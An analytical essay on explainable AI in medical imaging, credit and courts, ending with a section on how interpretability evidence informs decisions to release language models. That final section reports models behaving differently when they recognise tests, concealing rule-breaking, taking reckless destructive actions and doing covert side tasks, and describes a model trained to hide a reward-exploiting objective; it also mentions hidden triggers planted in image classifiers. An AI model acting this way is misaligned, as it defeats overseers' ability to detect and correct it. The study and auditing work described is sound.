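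People need some expertise to check an explanation, but more expertise doesn't always make the explanation more useful. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) found that annotated advice helped physicians who were not radiologists when the advice was correct. Nicolson and colleagues note that the radiologists in that study did not improve significantly. A physician who knows what a collapsed lung looks like but might overlook a small one benefits most from an annotation. A specialist may have already found the collapse, while someone without training can't tell whether the marked area shows anything abnormal.

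The relative accuracy of the model and its users matters just as much. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, and the fetal age model outperformed the clinicians who used it. When the model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their average accuracy, even made-up reasons. A better test is whether the explanation makes people reject more wrong predictions without rejecting more right ones. None of the explanations given to the public in the dermatology study passed this test.

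The wider literature doesn't show which explanations are best. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases and found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations for medical images. They rejected another 90 papers at the final stage because no health professionals had evaluated the explanations.

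In several of the 51 studies, explanations based on similar cases or named concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and measured performance. Attributions more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear. This is consistent with the idea that people benefit from explanations they can check. However, the review combines studies of different tasks, models and users, so the type of explanation may not have caused these differences. In the dermatology experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow wrong predictions when shown similar images than when shown heatmaps.

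Many studies in this field are also small. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and they rate none with fewer than 20 as low-risk. By this rule, the mammography trial with six radiologists would be high-risk, and the fetal age study with ten clinicians could be moderate at best. Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and a study with few clinicians can still be useful for finding problems.

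These experiments also measured people's reactions over a few sessions, but a radiologist may use the same software for years. She might learn which heat maps to ignore, or stop looking at them. The hospital's specification already requires a record of her reading before and after she opens the software's result. Once later scans have confirmed the diagnoses, the hospital can use those records to calculate how often radiologists wrongly accept or reject the software's results. It can also keep measuring whether the heat map makes any difference by switching it off for randomly chosen weeks.

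## Alternatives to explaining an opaque model

A hospital that switches off a failed heat map still has to decide whether to use the model's score. The model is opaque, meaning that nobody can follow its decision rule. The hospital could replace it with an interpretable model, keep it based on its measured performance, or show radiologists how often it has been right on similar films.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

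Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box on every input would be a usable model in its own right, making the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether her case is among the other 10%, so she has little reason to trust the explanation or the model.

Matching an opaque model's results isn't enough to explain it either, because a simple model can reach the same results from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. The company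 that sells COMPAS keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't check this directly.

Opaque scores also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, but some may not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistyped 1% of entries at random, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error.

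Rudin's most disputed claim is that interpretable models need not be less accurate. An algorithm called CORELS produced this complete model for predicting an arrest within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
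4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimizes

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rule list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. The result shows that COMPAS was no more accurate for being secret, but a deep network might still have beaten both models. Rudin has better evidence from other projects. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organizers told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well. In a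 project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. Limited data rarely singles out one best model, and if many different models are almost equally accurate, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin calls this group of good models the Rashomon set. The argument depends on the set being large and varied, which Rudin suspects is common but can't guarantee for a particular problem. Developers have to find out by trying to build an interpretable model, which takes more expert time and harder computation than training a black box. Rudin proposes requiring sellers of black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable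 alternatives. A hospital or bank can already make this a condition of purchase.

### FlowXAI and the diagnosis of lymphoma

Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, and some medical data come in that form. Flow cytometry, for example, measures proteins on the surface of tens of thousands of individual blood cells. *Self-explaining artificial intelligence for the classification of B cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma* (Thrun, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowXAI, a system that uses these measurements to identify types of lymphoma.

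FlowXAI first flags samples with an unusual overall pattern, so that staff can check them and developers can leave them out of training. Several sets of rules then sort the cells into groups by the level of each protein, and each set produces a provisional diagnosis. A decision tree combines these diagnoses. If they agree completely, FlowXAI labels the combined diagnosis "confident". If they mostly agree, the label is "probable", and if they disagree substantially, it is "challenging". A doctor can see which cells led to the result and which thresholds defined them.

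Thrun and colleagues tested FlowXAI on 19,493 blood samples, splitting them at random into training and test sets 100 times. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and around 0 for guessing. FlowXAI averaged 0.818 at identifying the type of lymphoma, compared with 0.83 for an earlier deep learning system.

They then trained FlowXAI on 512 samples. The deep learning system had used 18,274, about 36 times as many, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as roughly a hundredfold.

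| System and label | Share of test samples | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---:|---:|
| FlowXAI, confident | 49% | 0.87 |
| FlowXAI, probable | 30% | 0.62 |
| FlowXAI, challenging | 21% | 0.23 |
| Deep learning system | 100% | 0.83 |

Trained on just 512 samples, FlowXAI beat the deep learning system only on the half of the samples it labeled confident, which were probably the easier ones. It did much worse on the rest. FlowXAI could still suit a small laboratory that sends difficult samples to a specialist, but these results don't show that 512 training samples can replace 18,274.

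At a second laboratory, which used different antibodies, the researchers retrained FlowXAI on 200 local samples. It distinguished lymphoma from normal blood with 99% accuracy on the 57% of typical samples it labeled confident. This suggests that the method can work at other laboratories when the model is retrained there, but not that a model trained at one laboratory would work at another. All the tests used stored samples, so it is also unknown whether doctors make better diagnoses when they can see FlowXAI's rules.

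### How prototype networks classify images

Pixels have no individual meaning, so a short list of rules about them would explain nothing. Prototype networks instead compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built one called ProtoPNet and trained it to recognize 200 species of bird. It works in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell.
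2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten per species. If $d$ is the distance between a cell's numbers and a prototype's, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, their similarity is $\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$.
3. For each prototype, it keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the photograph.
4. It multiplies these similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

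During training, the developers replace each prototype with the closest patch from a real photograph of the same species, so users can see what the network is comparing. One photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity score of 3.954 with a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

ProtoPNet's similarities and weights are its actual calculation, unlike any post hoc explanation. Chen and colleagues found that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as an ordinary network of the same design, and that several ProtoPNets combined could match some of the best models of the time. They tested it on photographs of birds and cars, and cropped the bird photographs to the bird. These results are encouraging, but they are much less evidence than Rudin has for interpretable models on tabular data.

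### How prototypes can mislead

The weak point is the similarity score, because users can see that the network rated two patches as similar but not what made them similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues demonstrated this in two ways in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021). In one, they added imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. The network still identified the right species, but it matched the prototype of a bird's head to a bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had given the real head.

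Their other experiment is more relevant to hospitals, because nobody had to tamper with a finished model's input. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEGs, which left faint traces that the networks learned to use. When the researchers tested uncompressed versions of the same photographs, similarities dropped sharply, even though the images looked the same to a person. The display showed only matching parts of birds, so it did not reveal this shortcut. Hospitals that use different scanners or file settings could easily introduce a similar cue.

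Rudin mentions a network that relied on the word "portable", printed on some X-rays, and argues that an interpretable model would have exposed this reliance. A prototype network might have displayed the word as a prototype, but it would not have exposed a cue that people can't see.

Even without noise or compression, people often don't see the similarity. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) reports a study in which people judged 1,984 pairs of a prototype and the image part a network had matched to it. They considered the two conceptually close in 40% of ProtoPNet's pairs and 43% of the best method's. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, show several patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to tell, for example, that the network is matching a shade of blue. This should help with visible features but not with compression traces.

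Attackers can also manipulate prototype networks. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) altered prototypes and planted hidden triggers in such networks, and concluded that the visual matches give people a false sense of security. They also discuss how another design, the concept bottleneck model, defends against these attacks.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model decides in two stages. A neural network first scores a list of concepts that people have named in advance, and a simple rule then calculates the result from those scores alone. For a pneumothorax, the concepts might be a visible lung edge and missing lung markings beyond it. Suppose the rule is

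$$\text{score} = 0.6 \times \text{edge} + 0.4 \times \text{missing markings},$$

with an alert above 0.5. If a film gets 0.8 for the edge and 0.2 for the missing markings, its score is 0.56 and the software raises an alert. A radiologist who sees no edge on the film can change 0.8 to 0, and the score falls to 0.08. She can check each concept by looking, and she can see exactly how her correction affects the result.

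However, the network that scores the concepts is still opaque. If most training films with a visible edge also had a chest drain, the network may have learned to report an edge whenever it detects a drain. The screen would then show a plausible medical reason for a result that came from the drain. If developers train both stages together, the size of a concept score can also carry information unrelated to the concept. Limiting each concept to yes or no reduces this problem but can make the model less accurate. Experts also have to label the concepts on many training films, and the model can't use a sign they left off the list.

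Both designs therefore need the same tests as a heat map. For a concept bottleneck model, the hospital should measure how accurate each concept score is, including on films with a drain but no visible edge.

### Relying on validated performance

Some philosophers and doctors argue that explanations are unnecessary if a model performs well enough. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding them, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London argued that preferring an explainable model to a more accurate one can harm patients, because some will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about a model's decision for an individual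 patient, and that thorough validation is a more direct way to get safe and reliable models.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Unlike aspirin, a model can change whenever its vendor updates it, and a new scanner can change its inputs. Regulators also approve drugs because patients did better in trials, whereas developers often validate a model only by comparing its results with correct answers on stored films. If hospitals treated models like drugs, they would need trials of people using the model, followed by monitoring.

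In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) separates arguments about outcomes from arguments about fair procedure. On outcomes, he argues that an accurate model doesn't always lead to accurate decisions. In one experiment he cites, a model was 86% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 55.5% accurate without its advice and 53.9% accurate with it, because they usually kept their own answer when the model disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate assistant made less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

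Explanations would not necessarily solve the problem. Buijsman accepts that most trials of existing explanations found little or no improvement, and suggests that these explanations failed to give people real understanding. That may be true, but the benefit of better explanations remains largely unproven. In the most relevant experiment he cites, people worked on reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that became less accurate partway through. Those who had received only answers relied on it more than those who had also received explanations, and heavier reliance led to worse results after the change.

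Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque model still produces better results than the alternative, there is no outcome-based argument against it. Running the trial would therefore settle the dispute about outcomes. A model also doesn't have to be opaque to be accurate, since the studies he cites found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

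Procedural arguments for explanation apply even if explanations don't change outcomes. People who know the reasons for a decision can present their case, plan their lives around the rules, and challenge mistakes. A rejected loan applicant can do none of this if the lender can say only that its model is usually right. Buijsman discusses other philosophers who argue that patients need reasons for the sake of their dignity and autonomy, and that anyone who uses AI to exercise power over others owes them an explanation. The law already requires reasons for some decisions.

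Publishing a model's purpose, error rates and bias test results meets part of this demand. It lets people object to the system as a whole. However, it doesn't help someone who accepts the system but thinks its decision about her was wrong.

A post hoc explanation may not help an applicant whom a bank has refused. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that whoever gives a reason must be able to answer questions about why it should count, and that explanation methods can't do this. An attribution can describe a cause of the refusal, but someone at the bank still has to defend using that cause as a reason.

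Buijsman's solution is to require an explanation of the decision, not of the model. Robbins, in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, had already drawn this distinction. An opaque model is then acceptable if a person can fully explain the final decision without referring to it. Buijsman gives three examples:

- **Sepsis:** the software suggests which tests would reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis, and doctors decide from the test results.
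- **Breast screening:** a radiologist and a model each read the mammogram independently, and a woman has further tests if either finds something suspicious.
- **Insurance:** a model pays claims that score highly enough, and an employee examines all the others without its help.

The sepsis example fits the principle best. In breast screening, if only the model flags a mammogram, the honest explanation for the recall is that the software flagged it and nobody knows exactly why. This seems acceptable because the follow-up tests provide an independent diagnosis, but a false alarm still causes worry and expense. In the insurance example, employees know that they receive only claims the model did not approve for payment, which may make them more suspicious. The insurer could check for this by mixing in some high-scoring claims without telling employees which ones they are.

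### How reliable the model is on similar cases

Overall accuracy describes a model's average performance, but a radiologist wants to know how reliable the model is on the film she is reading. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney et al., 2025) tested a more specific figure with 272 members of the public, who used census data to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000. Some had help from a model that was right 80% of the time.

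The researchers produced the specific figure by training a decision tree to predict where the model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed the model's accuracy for the relevant group, such as 82.5%. Each participant made 40 judgments, and the model was wrong on eight of them. The model's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both suitably low for four of these errors and misleadingly high for the other four.

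| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---:|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction alone | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. They also beat the 80% they would have scored by always following the model, so they must have rejected some of its errors. But the gains were small, at one or two extra correct answers out of 40. Each group had only about 55 people, so the 2.5-point advantage of showing accuracy on similar people over showing the prediction alone could be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random.

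The extra information helped only when it was right. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, seeing the model's accuracy on similar people cut the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by 45% when that accuracy was low, but raised them by 88% when it was misleadingly high. Seeing the model's confidence cut the odds by 39% when the confidence was low and raised them by 179% when it was misleadingly high.

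*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) bases recommendations for doctors on this study. Its abstract describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this, because people who saw that figure accepted more of the confident errors than people who saw only the prediction. They may have accepted fewer than people who saw the model's confidence, but that difference was not significant. The abstract also doesn't mention that the confidence score raised accuracy at least as much as the figure for similar cases did. In addition, participants learned the correct answer after every judgment, whereas a radiologist may learn it days later or not at all.

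The hospital would need to choose carefully which figure to show the radiologist. Suppose the software finds no pneumothorax, and the screen shows that it was right on 94% of similar films with that result. It missed a pneumothorax on the other 6%, which is above the hospital's 4.8% threshold for ordering a scan, so the radiologist should order one. The 6% would be a better figure to show her, because 94% sounds reassuring even when the risk is high enough to justify a scan.

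Estimating that rate requires a lot of data. Even if the software had missed nothing, the hospital would need about 62 similar films to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 4.8%. Narrower groups are more relevant to the patient but contain fewer films. The screen should show the number of films along with the rate, and omit the rate when there are too few films.

### Choosing an option

The choice depends on what better transparency would cost, who is owed reasons, and what the user can check. The buyer can work through it in this order:

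1. **Compare an interpretable model with the opaque one on the same cases, using the costs in the specification.** Suppose that, for every 1,000 films, the opaque model misses 4 pneumothoraces and causes 60 unnecessary scans, while the interpretable model misses 6 and causes 50. If one miss is as bad as 20 unnecessary scans, the totals are 140 and 170. The hospital can then decide whether a rule that its radiologists can follow is worth the equivalent of 30 unnecessary scans.
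2. **If the interpretable model is too costly, find out whether anyone affected is owed reasons.** If so, a person must be able to make and explain any unfavorable decision without the opaque model.
3. **Test the people and the model together.** The trial should include any reliability figure that the screen will show.
4. **If the trial finds no benefit, do without the model.**

For typical specifications, this leads to the following choices:

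| Specification | Option to try first | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on a loan from application data and give the applicant reasons | A scorecard or short list of rules | Errors no more costly than an opaque model's |
| Identify a lymphoma from cell measurements, with expert review | Rules with a reliability label, as in FlowXAI | A trial on new patients |
| Alert a radiologist to a pneumothorax she can check on the film | An opaque model without a heat map, plus the rate of missed cases on similar films | Accuracy on patients without drains at other hospitals, and a trial with radiologists |
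| Select people for a follow-up test that will settle the diagnosis | An opaque model as an independent reader | Numbers of extra cases found and unnecessary recalls |
| Approve or refuse insurance claims | An opaque model that can only approve, with staff deciding the rest | Regular checks of approvals, and of whether staff refuse too many claims |
| Advise a judge who can't check the prediction | A published list of rules, or no model | Accuracy on local cases, and a trial of judges' decisions |
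| Find a fault in a model already in use | Tests that alter the inputs, since none of the alternatives replaces an audit | Access to the exact version in use |

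## Interpretability evidence in decisions to release AI models

Before releasing a general-purpose language model, a developer has to judge whether it is misaligned, meaning that it has harmful aims, and whether it hides what it knows or can do. Developers rely mostly on behavioral tests, but a model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test would pass them. Evidence from inside the model could expose this, and Anthropic regularly cites such evidence in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

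A decision to release a model is harder to check than the hospital's decision. A CT scan can show whether a patient had a pneumothorax, so the hospital can count its software's mistakes on 200 films, but no comparable test can confirm that a model has a harmful aim. If a released model never acts on such an aim, it may not have one, or the circumstances that would trigger it may not have come up yet. Few outsiders can repeat an analysis of the model's internals because they don't have the model file, and the developer, which does have it, earns money from the release.

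### What Anthropic found inside its models

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers found internal patterns linked to this recognition, used steering to suppress them, and reran the tests. The model behaved worse in some of them. This is fairly strong evidence that the recognition had improved the model's behavior, because the prompts stayed the same and only the internal patterns changed, but steering may have affected more than the recognition.

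Other evidence comes from reading a model's internals without changing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model, $V$, writes an English description of an activation $h$, which is a list of numbers from inside the network. A second copy, $R$, tries to recover $h$ from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for making $R(V(h))$ close to $h$.

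The numbers are harder to recover from a description that omits something important, so there is reason to expect the description to be at least partly true. However, the training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description could include invented details as long as the numbers can still be recovered from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods, such as varying the prompt. In the audit of Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model apparently took a situation to be a test but didn't say so in its writing.

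The findings for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, were more worrying. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card, patterns associated with rule violation, concealment and manipulation were regularly active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but concluded that the remaining risks were not negligible. It had introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools.

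In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive". The measurements probably don't fully support the word "aware". An active pattern associated with rule-breaking makes an innocent mistake less likely, but the pattern might also be active when a model is considering a rule and about to obey it. The pattern also doesn't show whether the model has an aim that lasts beyond the task.

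### How much the risk ratings rested on internal evidence

These findings had little visible effect on Anthropic's overall ratings. A later version of the June *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with different safeguards) corrected the alignment risk in its summary from "low" to "very low". In July, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Fable 5 and reported "no new concerning alignment properties". Such comparisons are reasonable when models are similar, but if the tests missed a hidden aim in the first model, they could easily miss it in the next one.

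In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Observed behavior therefore changed the rating, whereas the June finding about transgressive actions had been compatible with "very low". Three weeks later, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low" and referred readers to a separate risk report for the argument.

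Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides that argument into eight claims. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general, and unknown to the company, is very unlikely. It has four supports:

- Earlier Anthropic models give little reason to expect such misalignment.
- Experiments with deliberately adversarial training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
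- The training of the models in question was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Internal evidence belongs to the last of these, alongside many behavioral tests. Other claims concern safeguards that would probably limit the harm even if the model were misaligned. Removing all the internal evidence would therefore weaken the argument but not defeat it. Together, the four supports can justify "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognized tests and concealed its aims could undermine at least two of them, the assessment and Anthropic's experience with earlier models, because both depend on noticing problems.

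In the September card for Mythos 5.1, about four of the alignment assessment's 49 pages cover white-box analyses, which look inside the model. These pages are headed "Reliability of this alignment assessment". The summary's paragraph on alignment instead emphasizes behavioral audits and monitoring of the model in use. Internal evidence seems to serve mainly as a check on whether the behavioral tests can be trusted.

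Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks. The company took this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". The risk report also lists as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". If so, good behavior in tests would be weaker evidence than was assumed in the rating.

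Outsiders disagree about how well founded the ratings are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's judgments about small changes in risk "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides informally whether a model has crossed a threshold. He still tentatively agrees that the newest model's misalignment risk is low.

### What a score of 43% means

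The November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2 quantifies internal evidence. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated behavioral audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that "the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action". For evaluation awareness, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

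These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which mainly criticizes Anthropic for doing little to estimate the direction or size of this awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behavior. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might take a harmful action because it thinks the situation isn't real.

A rough calculation shows what else a reader needs. Let $r$ be the share of all audit transcripts in which the model misbehaves, and $u$ the share among the 57% without a high awareness score. Even if every instance of misbehavior came from that 57%,

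$$u \le \frac{r}{0.57} \approx 1.75\,r.$$

A 2% rate in the audit would then imply at most 3.5% in the transcripts where the model's choices didn't reflect suspicion. That would be reassuring if those transcripts resembled ordinary use and the scores were accurate. But suspicion isn't spread evenly: in the earlier Mythos Preview, clear written signs of it appeared mainly in extreme or obviously test-like scenarios, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary of that model's card. The 43% may therefore include the most dangerous situations, and the audit would provide little evidence of how the model would act in them if it thought they were real.

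Anthropic could help by publishing separate misbehavior rates for high-scoring and low-scoring transcripts, and by repeating the high-scoring ones with the relevant patterns turned down. The trend is also hard to extend backwards. The white-box analysis of Mythos Preview found that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, but that figure includes any transcript where the model privately considered that it might be in a test, whether or not this affected a choice.

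### A developer explaining its own model

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and it chose the tools, the transcripts and the results it published. It has disclosed unflattering findings, including the signs of concealment and the 43% figure, but readers can't tell which analyses it left out or whether another team using the same tools would have described the patterns differently.

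The September card and the August risk report each include a review by Claude. Such a review could catch an omission or an exaggerated sentence, but it isn't independent. If Claude models share a hidden flaw, the reviewer may have it too.

Outsiders who have only the documents can find a missing method or an unsupported claim, but they need access to the model to find a wrong readout. The Centre for AI Security and Safety compared Anthropic's June system card with four of the company's earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were, but did not evaluate the models.

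OpenAI has begun to give outsiders more access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research organization Transluce, describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI, review the scope and quality of the company's alignment evaluations, and report to the public. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of four assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

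Transluce will mainly examine behavioral evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) names three approaches: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to provoke bad behavior. It does not list interpretability as a separate approach. To verify evidence about a model's internals, an outsider would need the same access as an auditor checking a vendor's heat map, and permission to publish results the developer dislikes.

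### Four teams and a planted objective

The lack of a known answer is the deepest problem, and researchers can avoid it by planting one. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They did this in stages:

1. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
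2. They rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these biases.
3. They trained it not to admit its objective when asked.

The model also exploited the other five biases, which nobody had rewarded. This suggests it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams who did not know the objective then had up to three days to investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. Between them, the successful teams examined the model's internal features, tried to provoke revealing behavior, and searched the training data.

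Three of the four teams succeeded, but the result doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the three winning teams had access to both the model's internals and the data, while the losing team had neither. Separating the two effects would have required one team with only the internals and another with only the data. The data were unusually helpful because they contained the documents from which the model had learned about the biases. A developer looking for an aim that arose by accident is unlikely to find documents describing it.

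A follow-up study of eight techniques showed that auditors with outside access can get further than the fourth team did. The model had learned to conceal its objective when speaking as the assistant, but it could reveal it when researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation. The researchers already knew the objective, so the study shows that the techniques can work but gives little evidence of how often an auditor would succeed with them.

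Later evidence is more favorable to tools that examine a model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool that describes activations in English outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data. This result addresses the main ambiguity in the four-team experiment. However, researchers planted the fault, and planted faults may be more distinct than accidental ones.

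The four-team experiment also had no sound model for comparison. Auditors who know or suspect that something is wrong may find a harmful aim in any model if they search long enough. Similarly, in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, heatmaps for sound models marked the irrelevant tag.

### Amodei's and Nanda's positions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers could develop an "MRI for AI", an examination with a high chance of revealing a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would examine a model, train it to correct any problems they found, and examine it again. He set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that something like the full examination would be possible within five to ten years.

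Amodei wants an internal examination mainly because it can be independent of training. Training can teach a model to look aligned, so trained behavior is poor evidence of alignment. He compares interpretability to a test set, the data that developers keep out of training so they can measure performance fairly. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on interpretability results. He also cites the experiment with planted objectives as early evidence that the tools are useful in practice, though he claims only that some teams used them productively.

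In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expects that no current line of research, whether it examines internals or behavior, will give highly reliable assurance about systems far more capable than people. Existing tools reconstruct a network's activity imperfectly, and the part they miss could matter. Finding a pattern linked to deception is also much easier than proving that a model contains none. Nanda still considers interpretability worthwhile as one of several defenses, for example to investigate strange behavior or to make other tests more informative.

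The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest, since Amodei also wants to combine interpretability with other methods. They differ on how much a clean result could ever count for. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and that none of its checks raises false alarms. If every check comes back clean, the remaining chance depends on how many such aims the checks find:

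| Checks | Chance of a hidden aim after clean results |
|---|---:|
| One check that finds 60% | 2.1% |
| Two checks that each find 60% and miss independently | 0.8% |
| Two checks that each find 60% and miss the same aims | 2.1% |
| One check that finds 95% | 0.3% |

Amodei hopes for the case in the last row. Nanda's approach needs something like the second row, and the third row shows its weakness. If two behavioral checks both fail because the model recognizes that it is being tested, the second check adds nothing. A tool that examines the model's internals with mediocre accuracy could then be more useful than another good behavioral test, provided it fails on different models than the existing checks do.

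### What evidence would separate them

A single success like that of the three teams is compatible with both positions. The most direct evidence would be a blind trial in which auditors use only interpretability tools to examine many models with different kinds of planted aims and an equal number with none. If the auditors found all of 59 planted aims, developers could be 95% confident that the tools find at least 95% of aims like those. The false alarm rate on the models without planted aims would matter just as much, because a tool that flagged every model would also catch all 59.

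Planted aims may be easier to find than natural ones, so the trial would need a second part. When a released model does something seriously harmful, auditors who don't know what happened could rerun the original internal checks on the version the developer examined before release. If a tool repeatedly gave clear warnings before behavioral tests did, that would support Amodei. If people could find the explanation only after they knew what to look for, that would fit Nanda's view of interpretability as an aid to investigation.

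Interpretability tools also have to keep working as models improve. A trial on today's models could therefore refute Amodei's hopes for 2027 more easily than Nanda's forecast about much more capable systems. Developers would have to repeat the trial on each generation of models and test whether training that affects a model's internal patterns makes its aims harder to find.

Research priorities have since moved towards Nanda's position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and other members of the Google DeepMind team announced that they had shifted from ambitious attempts at reverse-engineering networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks,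 and now favors work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey doesn't present this as a defeat for interpretability. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers who rely on written reasoning may miss more, and internal monitoring becomes more urgent. This need is a good reason to use the tools now. But whether an internal check that finds no problems should make a developer more willing to release a model still depends on detection rates, which nobody has measured on a large enough set of models.

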